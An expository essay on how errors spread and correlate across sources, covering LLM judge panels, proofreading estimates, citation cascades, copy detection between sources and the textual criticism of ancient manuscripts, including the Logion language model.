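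Adding judges does not necessarily reduce errors. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a case in which every judge is better than chance, but a method that assumes the judges are independent keeps making errors at a constant rate however many are added. The judges sometimes agree on the wrong answer, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

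A method that accounts for how the judges' votes depend on each other can do far better in the same case. In a simpler example from the paper, each judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the correct answer is, so no single vote is informative. If the correct answer is "yes", the judges tend to vote together, in either direction. If it is "no", their votes split about evenly. So when nearly all of a large panel votes "no", that is strong evidence for "yes". This inference requires knowing or learning which voting pattern goes with which answer, and the votes alone cannot establish that.

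### Counting the errors that nobody found

Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, addresses a related problem, estimating how many errors remain in a text after two proofreaders have checked it independently. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second proofreader found half of the 20 errors that the first found, so presumably found about half of all the errors in the text, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain.

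In general, if the proofreaders find $a$ and $b$ errors with $c$ in common, the estimated total is $ab/c$, and Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the number that both missed as

$$\frac{(a-c)(b-c)}{c}.$$

Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many of the next catch have marks. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) built a more realistic mathematical model of Polya's problem and estimated how well the formula performs.

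Suppose the text also contains 12 errors that neither proofreader can see, perhaps because the author misremembered some dates and both proofreaders compare the printed pages only with the author's manuscript. The text then contains 42 errors, of which 17 remain unnoticed, but the lists still have 20 and 15 entries with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30. Polya's "essential assumption" is that the two proofreaders' chances of noticing a misprint are independent, and these 12 errors violate it because both proofreaders are certain to miss them.

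The estimate can be badly wrong even if every error is visible. Suppose a text has 20 easy errors that each of two proofreaders finds 90% of the time and 20 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each proofreader finds 20 errors, and they have about 16 in common. The formula gives a total of about 24 errors, which would leave only about one unfound, but about 16 remain.

Software engineers use capture-recapture to estimate how many defects a team of inspectors has missed. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the method could substantially underestimate the number of defects. It recommends a version that assumes some defects are harder to find than others. This version helps with defects that inspectors occasionally catch, but the inspectors' lists contain no information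 about defects that none of them could find.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A majority can be wrong about something that a minority knows. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not correct the result, because people who answered yes were about as confident as those who answered no.

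The researchers also asked each person to predict how others would vote, and chose the answer that got more votes than people predicted. Suppose 60% of people would say yes, Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, if it were not, and 90% would if it were. People who know these figures but are unsure of the answer will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, so "no" gets more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues call this the "surprisingly popular" answer, and here it is correct.

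They also prove that votes and confidence levels alone can never settle the question, even if an unlimited number of people reason perfectly. Any answer is compatible with them under some set of background beliefs. Their model of the Philadelphia question and of a similar one, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, illustrates the proof. The average predictions in this table follow from the figures in their model:

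| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Someone who saw only the first three rows could not tell the two questions apart, so any rule based only on those rows would get one question wrong. The predictions distinguish the questions because they add new data about what people know.

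In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. It was especially useful for art. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals got this right only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counted that shared knowledge once for every voter.

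Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that misleading evidence can still make the method choose a wrong answer. The method depends on some people having better evidence and voting accordingly. If a teacher had asked biology students in 1950 whether humans have 48 chromosomes, nearly all would have said yes. If they had predicted a 95% yes vote and everyone had then voted yes, 48 would have been the surprisingly popular answer, because yes would have received more votes than predicted. Including cytologists who had seen 46 might not have changed the result, because those who blamed their technique would also have voted yes.

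### What contradictions can prove

If two people give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on every question, they could have got any number of the answers right, from none to all. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) bases an evaluation method on this asymmetry. The method rules out scores that are arithmetically impossible, without assuming anything about how errors arise.

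For example, a test has ten questions, each with the answer *a* or *b*, and a candidate answers *a* four times and *b* six times. If the answer key has seven *a*'s, the candidate cannot have got exactly three *a* answers and one *b* answer right, whatever the questions were about. If only one *b* answer was right, the other five should have been *a*. Together with the three correct *a* answers, that makes eight *a*'s, one more than the key contains.

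*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the same reasoning to build an alarm that goes off when at least one judge must be below a required standard. It gives no false positives. In one test, a panel of human experts and GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the better one or calling a tie. Their totals proved that at least one of them was right less than about 46% of the time on some type of verdict. GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties, so the alarm was correct but greatly understated the problem. The alarm could not have proved anything about the judges if they had given identical verdicts.

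### Shared error between language models

A contradiction within each source's answers can expose a shared error even when the sources agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this to study pairs of language models that judge the same claims. They call it a false agreement when both models accept a false claim. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement is

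$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors coincide on 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, when the weaker model makes every mistake the better one makes.

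Measuring how often models agree on false claims normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues get around this by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The paper calls the share of pairs on which this happens the consistency floor, and it is a lower bound on false agreement.

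Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, although the rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip, and someone who does not know which number is larger cannot distinguish it from a correct answer.

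They prove that the floor is the best possible lower bound without assumptions about which claims are true. The corresponding upper bound is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, which is usually too high to be useful. If the models in the example accepted a common claim in 95 of the 100 pairs, the rate of false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 95%. No amount of unlabelled data can show how often both models flip the same pair, because relabelling the true claim as false would turn correct agreement into a shared flip without changing any answer.

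The experiments covered five datasets and 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The datasets contained simple factual statements, answers that reflect popular misconceptions, questions about short passages, inferences from one text to another, and opinions in film reviews. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to answering "yes". They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from the model's internal numbers as it processes the text. One type, mass-mean, uses the difference between the average internal numbers for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression.

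When the researchers adjusted the models' answers to accept as many claims as the mass-mean probes did, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for pairs of probes. Nearly all the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, which reduced the overlap expected from independent errors from 9.3% to 5.4%. The overlap due to correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

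The consistency floor caught 71–98% of false agreements in the models' unadjusted answers, depending on the dataset. These figures were high partly because many models tended to say yes and so accepted both claims in a pair. After adjusting for this tendency, the floor caught 30–78%. For probes, it caught 5–77%. The mass-mean probes had the lowest figure on the passage questions, where 73% of their false agreements were shared flips. Training a model to answer more consistently can therefore lower the floor without reducing the number of shared errors.

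Gorbett and colleagues also tested Dawid and Skene's method as a way to estimate an upper limit on false agreement. On the film reviews, the true rate exceeded the estimated limit for about two thirds of the model pairs. The method had counted some of the models' shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

Earlier studies had found that models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, which suggests pairing models from different families. Here, doing so reduced the correlation between probe errors but had little effect on false agreement:

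| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

This is partly because two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. They could only appear in mixed pairs, which made mixed pairs look worse. But even without those models, mixing families lowered false agreement by only 0.9 percentage points with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic ones. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing correlation modestly does little. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is more useful than choosing models by family.

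Finally, the researchers trained a detector to find false agreements among the claims that both probes accepted. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen false agreement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%. With mass-mean probes, the detector scored 82% on the kind of data it was trained on and 64% on datasets outside its training data. With logistic probes, it scored 73% and 66%.

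The detector is consistent with the impossibility argument, because it learned from claims people had already labelled true or false. The labels also mattered more than having two models to compare. A detector that used the internals of only one model did just as well, and probes trained simply to recognise true claims did better, at 90%. Another method, which needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes, treated an agreement as suspicious if either probe had been close to rejecting the claim. It scored 77% with logistic probes and 71% with mass-mean probes.

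On the simple factual statements, reviewers who checked the 10% of agreed claims that the mass-mean detector ranked most suspicious would have found 78% of the false agreements, or 38% if the detector had trained only on the other datasets. The detector did worse than chance in 67 of the 428 tests on unfamiliar data, so reviewers who relied on it in those cases would have tended to check correct claims first.

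## Errors spread by citation

A reader who sees only the sources' answers has to guess which sources copied from others. Copying is easier to trace in scientific papers because they cite the works they rely on. Researchers have traced the citations for several well-known claims and found that some were supported by hardly any evidence, despite having hundreds of sources.

Such claims spread by a *citation cascade*. Authors accept a claim because earlier authors have repeated it, and their own papers then give later authors one more paper to cite. Each paper looks like an independent source, even if its author only copied the claim.

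### Many citations, few experiments

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how a claim spread through citations in research on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers said that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein also found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules. He recorded every statement about the claim and the papers cited for it, which gave him a network of 675 citations.

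He then compared ten papers that reported experiments. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres and the remaining seven had five or fewer, although a typical biopsy contains thousands. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to the ten. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so authors seem to have avoided citing the neglected papers because of their results rather than who wrote them.

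Greenberg uses *amplification* to mean the growth of a claim through citations to papers that have no data on it. He measured it by counting citation paths. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. Path counts exaggerate the growth, since one new citation of a review adds a path for every chain that leaves the review. But they show which papers readers relied on. Four review articles by a single research group were on 95% of the paths.

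Claims also changed on the way. One paper had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" with it in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation, and over the next ten years those citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths. Another paper had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg calls this hardening *transmutation*. Of 37 citations for claims about that order of events, nine were *dead ends*, meaning that the cited paper did not address the question at all. (Language models sometimes go further and cite papers that do not exist.)

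To test the effect of neglecting critical results, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who made the claim also acknowledged the contrary findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities. He did not test experimentally whether the claim was true.

A doubtful result does not always spread far through citation. In *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, Van der Vet and Nijveen (2016) traced citations of a 2012 *Nature* paper about cell death, which the journal retracted in 2014 after other groups could not reproduce it. A year later, 57 papers cited it directly, and only two of them showed any awareness of the retraction. More than 1,500 others were linked to it only indirectly, through the papers they cited. Van der Vet and Nijveen read the ten of these that shared its vocabulary, and none repeated the result. Two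 later studies suggested that the result might have been right.

### Irrigation's share of food and water

Almost any paper on farming can cite a round number about the world's water in its introduction, whereas most authors have no use for a finding about one protein. For fifty years, authors have written that irrigated agriculture produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) collected 3,693 documents that gave one of these figures or were cited for one. They checked whether each document had its own data, cited another source, did neither, or did not contain the figure.

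About 30% of the documents were endpoints, where a chain of citations stops. Having so many endpoints makes the figures look independently confirmed, but only about 1.5% of the cited documents had original data. (Elsewhere the paper gives 1.5% as a share of the endpoints alone.) For the food figure, 40% of citation paths ended in a document that did not contain it, and another 40% ended in one that stated it without data or a citation. For the water figure, both shares were 30%. So about 80% of the paths for food and 60% for water led to no data. At least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% food figure, but the report does not mention it.

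These percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers could not obtain the documents at the end of another 11% of paths, and the formula in their methods section counts a document if any path from it leads to an unsupported endpoint, even if another path leads to data.

The oldest primary source for the 40% figure is a forecast from the 1970s, in which M. I. L'vovich estimated how much of the world's grain would have to come from irrigated land in 2000. Only one document in the network cites him, so his forecast probably did little to spread the figure. The most cited authority is Aquastat, the water database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its figures for irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and it has repeated the same values since 1995.

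Hedges disappeared in this network too, as when "up to 40%" became "40%". About 9% of citation paths turned an uncertain claim into a firm one, but about 8% did the reverse.

Puy and colleagues then recalculated both figures. They repeatedly drew values for farmland, harvests and water use from the ranges in published datasets and models, and calculated irrigation's share each time. Irrigation's share of wheat and maize production ranged from 18% to 50%, and was below 40% in 80% of the simulations. Its share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, and was between 70% and 85% in 95% of the simulations. Both familiar figures are therefore still possible, and the one for water is more likely to be too low than too high. Tracing the citations had shown that authors lacked support for the figures, but not that the figures were false.

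### Claims that return to their authors

Dozens of papers state that lichens dominate about 8% of the Earth's land surface. *Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) traces the figure to a 1974 seminar, where the prominent lichen researcher Vernon Ahmadjian mentioned it and nobody asked where it came from. Douglas Larson, who later co-wrote the paper, heard it there as a graduate student. He repeated it at a conference in 1986 and in the published proceedings a year later, without naming Ahmadjian. In 1995 Ahmadjian gave the figure in a letter to the journal *BioScience* on the importance of lichens and credited Larson, evidently not realising that he was himself Larson's source.

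Drotos and colleagues found the claim in 76 academic articles. At least 12 dropped the hedge, 17 changed the number to something between 6% and 10%, and 18 replaced "dominated" with another idea, such as cover or diversity. Neither the number of articles nor the discovery that the citation chain is circular is evidence for or against the 8% figure. Nobody has surveyed lichens worldwide, so 8% could still be about right.

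A loop like this can form between Wikipedia and the press within days. In February 2009, as Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg was becoming Germany's economics minister, an anonymous contributor added "Wilhelm" to his long list of given names on German Wikipedia. The newspaper *Bild* printed the false name on its front page, and *Spiegel Online* and other outlets used it too. When Wikipedia editors questioned the name, they used *Spiegel Online* as evidence that it was real. The contributor then explained the prank on BILDblog, a website that monitors the German press. Unlike the lichen figure, this claim was easy to check, since any reporter could have asked the minister.

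### When the correction needs correcting

Publishing a correction does not necessarily stop an error from spreading. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) read 613 articles that cited at least one of three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. Of those articles, 468 affirmed the effect, 105 were neutral and only 40 rejected it. Of the 468, 404 cited the critique as if it supported the effect, often just by referring to it while discussing how to avoid the effect.

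These numbers do not show that the critiques failed to persuade readers. As Letrud and Hernes acknowledge, a researcher who stops believing in the Hawthorne effect has little reason to mention it, so the count may leave out the people the critiques convinced. Their silence also means that later readers will mostly find articles that affirm the effect.

A correction can also be a legend. In a popular story, a nineteenth-century chemist misplaced a decimal point, textbooks overstated the iron in spinach tenfold, and Popeye ate spinach as a result. The blood specialist Terence Hamblin told most of it in the Christmas issue of the *British Medical Journal* in 1981, in an article about fraud and error in science. The criminologist Mike Sutton repeated it in a lecture in December 2009 to show what bad data can do, and looked for the original source the next day.

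*Spinach, Iron and Popeye* (Sutton, 2010) describes the search for the story's source. Sutton had taken the story from a BBC web page, which gave no references. Wikipedia's article on Popeye relied on the same page. A *Guardian* article linked to an Indiana University site, which gave no references either. Other accounts went back no further than Hamblin, who listed 13 sources, none of them about spinach. When Sutton wrote to him, Hamblin could not remember where he had read the story.

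Sutton at first accused Hamblin of inventing the decimal-point story, but later found an older version. In a 1972 lecture, the nutritionist Arnold Bender, crediting a Dutch colleague, had said that the fame of spinach "may well have grown from a misplaced decimal point". In 1977 he wrote that it "appears to have been based on" one, and by 1981 Hamblin was stating this as fact. In a 2010 blog post, *Spinach*, Hamblin accepted that the explanation was wrong and supposed that he had read something derived from Bender. In an article on McGill University's website, a science writer recalls believing Bender partly because Hamblin seemed to confirm him, though the two accounts probably had the same origin.

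Early chemists did overestimate the iron in spinach. A 1909 analysis gave 445 milligrams per 100 grams of dried spinach, ten times the modern value, but Sutton found no misplaced decimal point behind it. In *Spinach in Blunderland*, Mielewczik and Moll (2016) report that Sutton later blamed contamination from heating dishes and other poor laboratory work. They also found an encyclopedia that called spinach rich in iron as early as 1852. *The wrong old narrative*, a blog post, suggests that Bender's story began as a garbled memory of a real 1939 decimal error about butter beans. A journal printed the correction directly below a summary of research on spinach and other vegetables. The guess is plausible but needs evidence that Bender or his colleague saw that page.

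Ole Bjørn Rekdal's paper *Academic Urban Legends* shows that the story of the decimal point contained as many unsupported statements as the belief it was meant to correct (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2014). Some versions of the story also overcorrected. Sutton cites US government tables in which a serving of boiled spinach has more iron than a hamburger of similar weight, although the body can use only a fraction of the spinach's iron.

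### Tracing a claim to its origin

*Provenance* is the chain of copying and citation that leads from a claim back to whatever evidence it rests on. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, traced it for a famous quotation. Stewart was the US Surgeon General in the late 1960s and supposedly declared that it was time to "close the book on infectious diseases". Their search can be set out in five steps:

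1. Collect the different versions. Some authors dated the remark to 1969 and others to 1967, and some had Stewart addressing Congress while others had him speaking to state health officials.
2. Find the earliest one. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake searched newspapers, books, journals and congressional records. The first reports they found dated from May 1989, when two newspapers covered a conference on new viruses.
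3. Find out where the earliest authors got it. One of the conference's organisers later cited a personal communication about a speech at Johns Hopkins University in 1969. The person who had passed this on had not heard the speech.
4. Read the original. The university's archive had no such speech from 1969 but did have one from 1968. A best-selling book had cited a different speech, from 1967, and the text of that one also survives.
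5. Check whether the original supports the claim. In 1968 Stewart said that "a vigilant effort will always be required" against infections, and in 1967 he said that "warning flags are still flying".

Spellberg and Taylor-Blake conclude that Stewart never made the statement. The failed search shows that the writers who quoted him had no good source, but it cannot quite prove that he never said it, because he might have done so where nobody took notes, and he himself could not recall whether he had. Their broader point was sound, since other prominent doctors of the period are on record as believing that medicine had beaten infectious disease.

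Tracing an error through citations is slow, and it works only where people recorded their sources. Mielewczik and Moll argue that citation networks miss much of how ideas spread, because scientists also pick them up from journalists and popular culture. *Micropublications* proposes a format in which each claim in a biomedical paper links to the specific statements, data and methods that support it. Software could then follow the links, though authors would still have to choose the right ones.

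### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

When authors do not say whom they copied, a shared mistake can reveal the copying. The BBC page and the Wikipedia article on Popeye both misspelled the name of the chemist Emil von Wolff as "Wolf". *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) reports a clearer case from surgery. Of 51 studies of an operation for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, 14 cited the same lecture from 1944. The lecture was a general talk on chest surgery that included one case report. No literature search on the operation would have found it, so the authors must have taken the reference from each other.

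In 2009 the computer scientists Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava built an algorithm on this principle, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources will often agree on the truth but seldom on the same mistake. Suppose each source is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and then picks at random among $n$ wrong answers. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability

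$$n\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}.$$

If one source copies each answer from the other with probability $c$, and otherwise works independently, the probability becomes

$$c\,\varepsilon + (1-c)\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}.$$

With an error rate of 10%, ten possible wrong answers and a copying rate of 80%, the comparison looks like this:

| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Odds of copying multiply by |
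|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 81% | 88.2% | 1.09 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.1% | 8.0% | 80 |
| Different answers | 18.9% | 3.8% | 0.2 |

Suppose two sources agree on 18 of 20 questions. If all 18 shared answers are right, the odds that one source copied the other fall to about a fifth of what they were. If two of the 18 are wrong, the odds rise about a thousandfold. Editors of old texts have long used shared errors in the same way to work out which manuscripts descend from which.

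Like Dawid and Skene's method, the algorithm has no answer key and improves its guesses in rounds. It first treats the most popular answers as correct and looks for sources that share unpopular ones. Then it gives less weight to the probable copiers and works out the answers again. It can mistake independent sources for copiers when a wrong answer is tempting. If there were only one plausible wrong answer, as when people name Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania, independent sources would share it more often, and the 80 in the table would drop to about 8.

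If six biology textbooks from 1950 shared several odd misprints, the algorithm could treat their agreement that humans have 48 chromosomes as evidence from roughly one source. But it would still accept 48, because none of them gave another number.

### When the studies are real but share a flaw

Tracing and copy detection both look for claims that have no evidence of their own. They miss an error when many researchers have made real observations with the same faulty method, because every citation chain then ends in data. Some of the irrigation figures have this problem. The models behind the recalculated range for water all use one map of irrigated land, although at least four others exist and can differ by a factor of up to a hundred for the same patch of ground. This is one reason Puy and colleagues think their range is too narrow.

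The lung operation is a harder case. Treasure counts more than 100 studies that followed patients after surgeons removed tumours from their lungs. The patients and their survival times were real, and many were alive five years later. Surgeons assumed that almost none of these patients would have lived that long without the operation, so they concluded that it had saved them.

But surgeons chose which patients to operate on, and they preferred people with few tumours and slow-growing disease. Treasure gives the example of 1,000 patients whose cancer has spread, of whom perhaps 50 would live for a long time without surgery. If surgeons pick the 100 with the best prospects, and those include the 50, half of the operated patients will live for a long time even if the operation does nothing. Another study that follows only operated patients will find the same thing, however carefully researchers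 collect the data.

Exposing the flaw requires looking at patients who did not have the operation. Treasure and his colleagues used a cancer registry to estimate five-year survival for comparable people. Their estimates were 55% and 50% for two groups in which surgeons had reported 40% and 41%. The comparison is rough because it matched patients on the original stage of their cancer and on how long they had already lived, but not on the state of their lungs. A randomised trial with 1,202 patients tested the wider policy of looking for spread early so that surgeons could remove it. Intensive monitoring found more cancers sooner, but 18.2% of the monitored patients died, compared with 15.9% of those whose doctors waited for symptoms.

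## Errors that all manuscripts or all historians share

Scribes rarely named the manuscript they were copying, so an editor of an ancient text has few citations to trace. Apart from fragments, the oldest manuscripts of Sophocles, Plato and Aristotle date from the ninth and tenth centuries, more than a thousand years after these authors wrote, and all of them are copies of copies. Editors had to learn to work out which manuscripts share an ancestor and to find mistakes that every surviving copy repeats.

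### Reconstructing a lost manuscript

The usual method is named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century German philologist, although several scholars developed it. Paul Maas set out its logic in a short 1927 book, *Textkritik*. Like Dong and colleagues' algorithm for detecting copies, the method relies on shared mistakes. Two manuscripts with the same strange mistake probably both descend from one that contained it.

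Suppose four manuscripts survive: A, B, C and D. C and D share several strange mistakes, but each lacks a line that the other has. Neither scribe can have copied the other's manuscript, so both manuscripts must descend from a lost one, γ. A few mistakes appear in all four manuscripts, which shows that they all descend from a single faulty copy. Editors call the latest such common ancestor the *archetype*, here ω.

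```
          original (lost)
                |
         archetype ω (lost)
          /     |     \
         A      B      γ (lost)
                      / \
                     C   D
```

In one sentence, A and B have "The guards swept by the north gate", while C and D have "The guards swept by the south gate". Each reading appears in two manuscripts, but C and D both got "south" from γ, so they count as one source. If the archetype had "south", the scribes of A and B must each have changed it to "north" independently, which is unlikely. The archetype almost certainly had "north".

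All four manuscripts have "swept", so the archetype had "swept" too. The author may have written "slept", but comparing the copies cannot show this, since they would look the same either way. The surrounding text might help an editor find the error. For example, if the enemy climbs in during the next sentence without waking anyone, an editor will suspect "slept". A correction that no manuscript supports is called a *conjecture*.

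The tree assumes that each scribe used only one manuscript. But many scribes compared several and mixed their readings. Editors call this contamination, and Maas admitted that he knew no remedy for it. If the scribe of B had looked up the doubtful word in A, the two manuscripts' agreement on "north" would count only once.

### Finding a mistake in every copy

Sometimes the transmitted words make no sense. In Petronius's *Satyricon*, a Roman novel of the first century, a dinner guest talks about a self-made man who has just died. The only manuscript of this passage has *abbas secrevit*, "the abbot separated", but the Roman world had no abbots yet. Editors print *ab asse crevit*, "he started with a penny". The scribe had doubled one letter and divided the words in the wrong place, perhaps because he was more familiar with the word *abbas*.

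Metre can reveal an omission that every manuscript shares. In Homer's verse, a short vowel at the end of a word usually drops out if the next word starts with a vowel, but it often stays before certain words, such as *oinos*, "wine". In the early eighteenth century the English scholar Richard Bentley realised that these words had once started with a *w* sound, which the manuscripts of Homer do not record. Some Greek inscriptions preserve the letter for this sound, and the Latin word for wine, *vinum*, also began with it.

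Ancient authors also quoted one another, and a quotation may preserve what the manuscripts lost. At the end of Virgil's fourth *Eclogue*, the manuscripts refer to a child "on whom his parents have not smiled". The first-century rhetoric teacher Quintilian quoted the line to illustrate a switch from plural to singular. His point works only if Virgil wrote *qui*, "those who have not smiled", instead of *cui*, "on whom". Many editors now print *qui*.

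Quotations can be wrong as well. The classicist Reeve discusses two lines in Euripides' *Andromache* that Stobaeus, the compiler of an ancient anthology, attributed to the comic poet Menander. Reeve argues that only the context in the play can settle the matter. If the passage is incomplete without the lines, Stobaeus was wrong, but if they do not belong there, he may have been right.

Editors often arrive at a conjecture by reading what they expect instead of what is on the page, and Battezzato (2019), in *Cognitive science, conjectures and papyri*, argues that this can lead them to the correct text. Cytologists kept finding 48 chromosomes in the same way. Scribes tended to replace unusual words with familiar ones, and an editor who "corrects" a rare but genuine word does the same damage. Editors therefore often prefer the more difficult reading when manuscripts disagree, but that rule doesn't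 help if no copy preserves the difficult reading.

One safeguard is to check whether different editors reached the same conjecture independently. The Italian philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro trusted such conjectures most (Battezzato, Graziosi and Haubold, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Greek Philology*). But editors who trained on the same grammars may share expectations, so their agreement is not fully independent either.

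### When an older copy turns up

A newly found manuscript can test a conjecture. In the standard Hebrew text of Isaiah 14:4, a taunt against the king of Babylon contains the word *madhebah*, which occurs nowhere else in the Bible. In the eighteenth century Johann David Michaelis proposed *marhebah*, roughly "fury". Some ancient translations also suggested this reading, and the Hebrew letters for *d* and *r* look much alike. The Great Isaiah Scroll, found near the Dead Sea in 1947 and about a thousand years older than the main medieval manuscripts, has *marhebah*.

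Papyri from Egypt have tested conjectures about Greek authors in the same way. A scrap of Polybius's *Histories* preserves a little of the text as it was before it was abridged, and it supports a modern conjecture. Scholars had also long guessed at the plot of Sophocles' *Tereus*, which survives only in fragments. Many of them placed one long speech in the opening scene, but a papyrus that overlaps with the speech shows that the chorus is already on stage. *Methodological Reflections on the Text and Action of Sophocles’ Tereus* describes many earlier conjectures about the play as "now seemingly proven false".

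A papyrus is also a copy, and its scribe could make mistakes. In the *Argonautica* of Apollonius of Rhodes, the medieval manuscripts give the sons of the north wind wings on their feet, while a papyrus has a similar-looking phrase that puts the wings on their temples. The papyrologist Michael Haslam preferred the papyrus because ancient sources mention wings in both places. But other papyri contain simplified readings, and Apollonius may have expected his audience to know about the second pair. Hulse (2021), in *Medea’s Passion and Rhetoric*, also had to argue for the two new readings he recommended from another papyrus of the poem. Even when a papyrus agrees with the medieval manuscripts against a conjecture, they may share a mistake that is older than the papyrus.

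Scholars have had many chances to check conjectures against papyri. Bernard Grenfell's survey, *The Value of Papyri for the Textual Criticism of Extant Greek Authors* (1919), mentions 189 papyri of surviving works that a colleague had reviewed in 1904, and nearly 300 more since then. These totals do not give a success rate for conjectures, and neither would a list of famous confirmations unless it also included the conjectures that papyri refuted.

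### A language model that looks for scribal errors

Philologists and computer scientists, mainly at Princeton, built Logion, which uses language models to find suspected errors in Greek texts. They tested it on the works of Michael Psellos, an eleventh-century Byzantine scholar, which run to about a million digitised words. According to the project's website, *Machine Learning for Greek Philology*, the group has since started on Aristotle, Galen and others.

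Logion's model learns by filling gaps. A program hides 15% of the tokens in a passage, the model predicts them from the text on both sides, and training adjusts it toward the right answers. To check a word $w$, the program hides it and compares its probability with that of the likeliest word $w'$ that differs from it by at most one letter:

$$\frac{\max_{w'} P(w' \mid \text{context})}{P(w \mid \text{context})}.$$

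Suppose a text has "The quick brown fox bumps over the lazy dog". If the model gives "bumps" a probability of 0.2% and "jumps" 20%, the ratio is 100, and the program flags "bumps". If the program looked only for improbable words, it would flag every rare word, but the ratio is high only if a very similar word would fit much better.

Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Logion*, first tested the method on errors they introduced deliberately. They changed one random letter in each of 615 paragraphs, averaging 230 words, so that the result was always a word Psellos used at least ten times and a spellchecker would not have caught it. The altered word had the highest ratio in its paragraph 90.5% of the time. In 98.1% of those cases, the model's first suggestion restored the original. Ranking words only by improbability would have put the altered word first 59.7% of the time.

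Scribes' mistakes were much harder to find than random ones. In *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (Brooks, Haubold and colleagues, 2024), an expert spent over 100 hours checking 1,000 words with high ratios. He judged 217 to be errors and 546 to be correct, and left 237 undecided. Of the errors, 42 came from digitisation, 114 from printed editions and only 61 from scribes.

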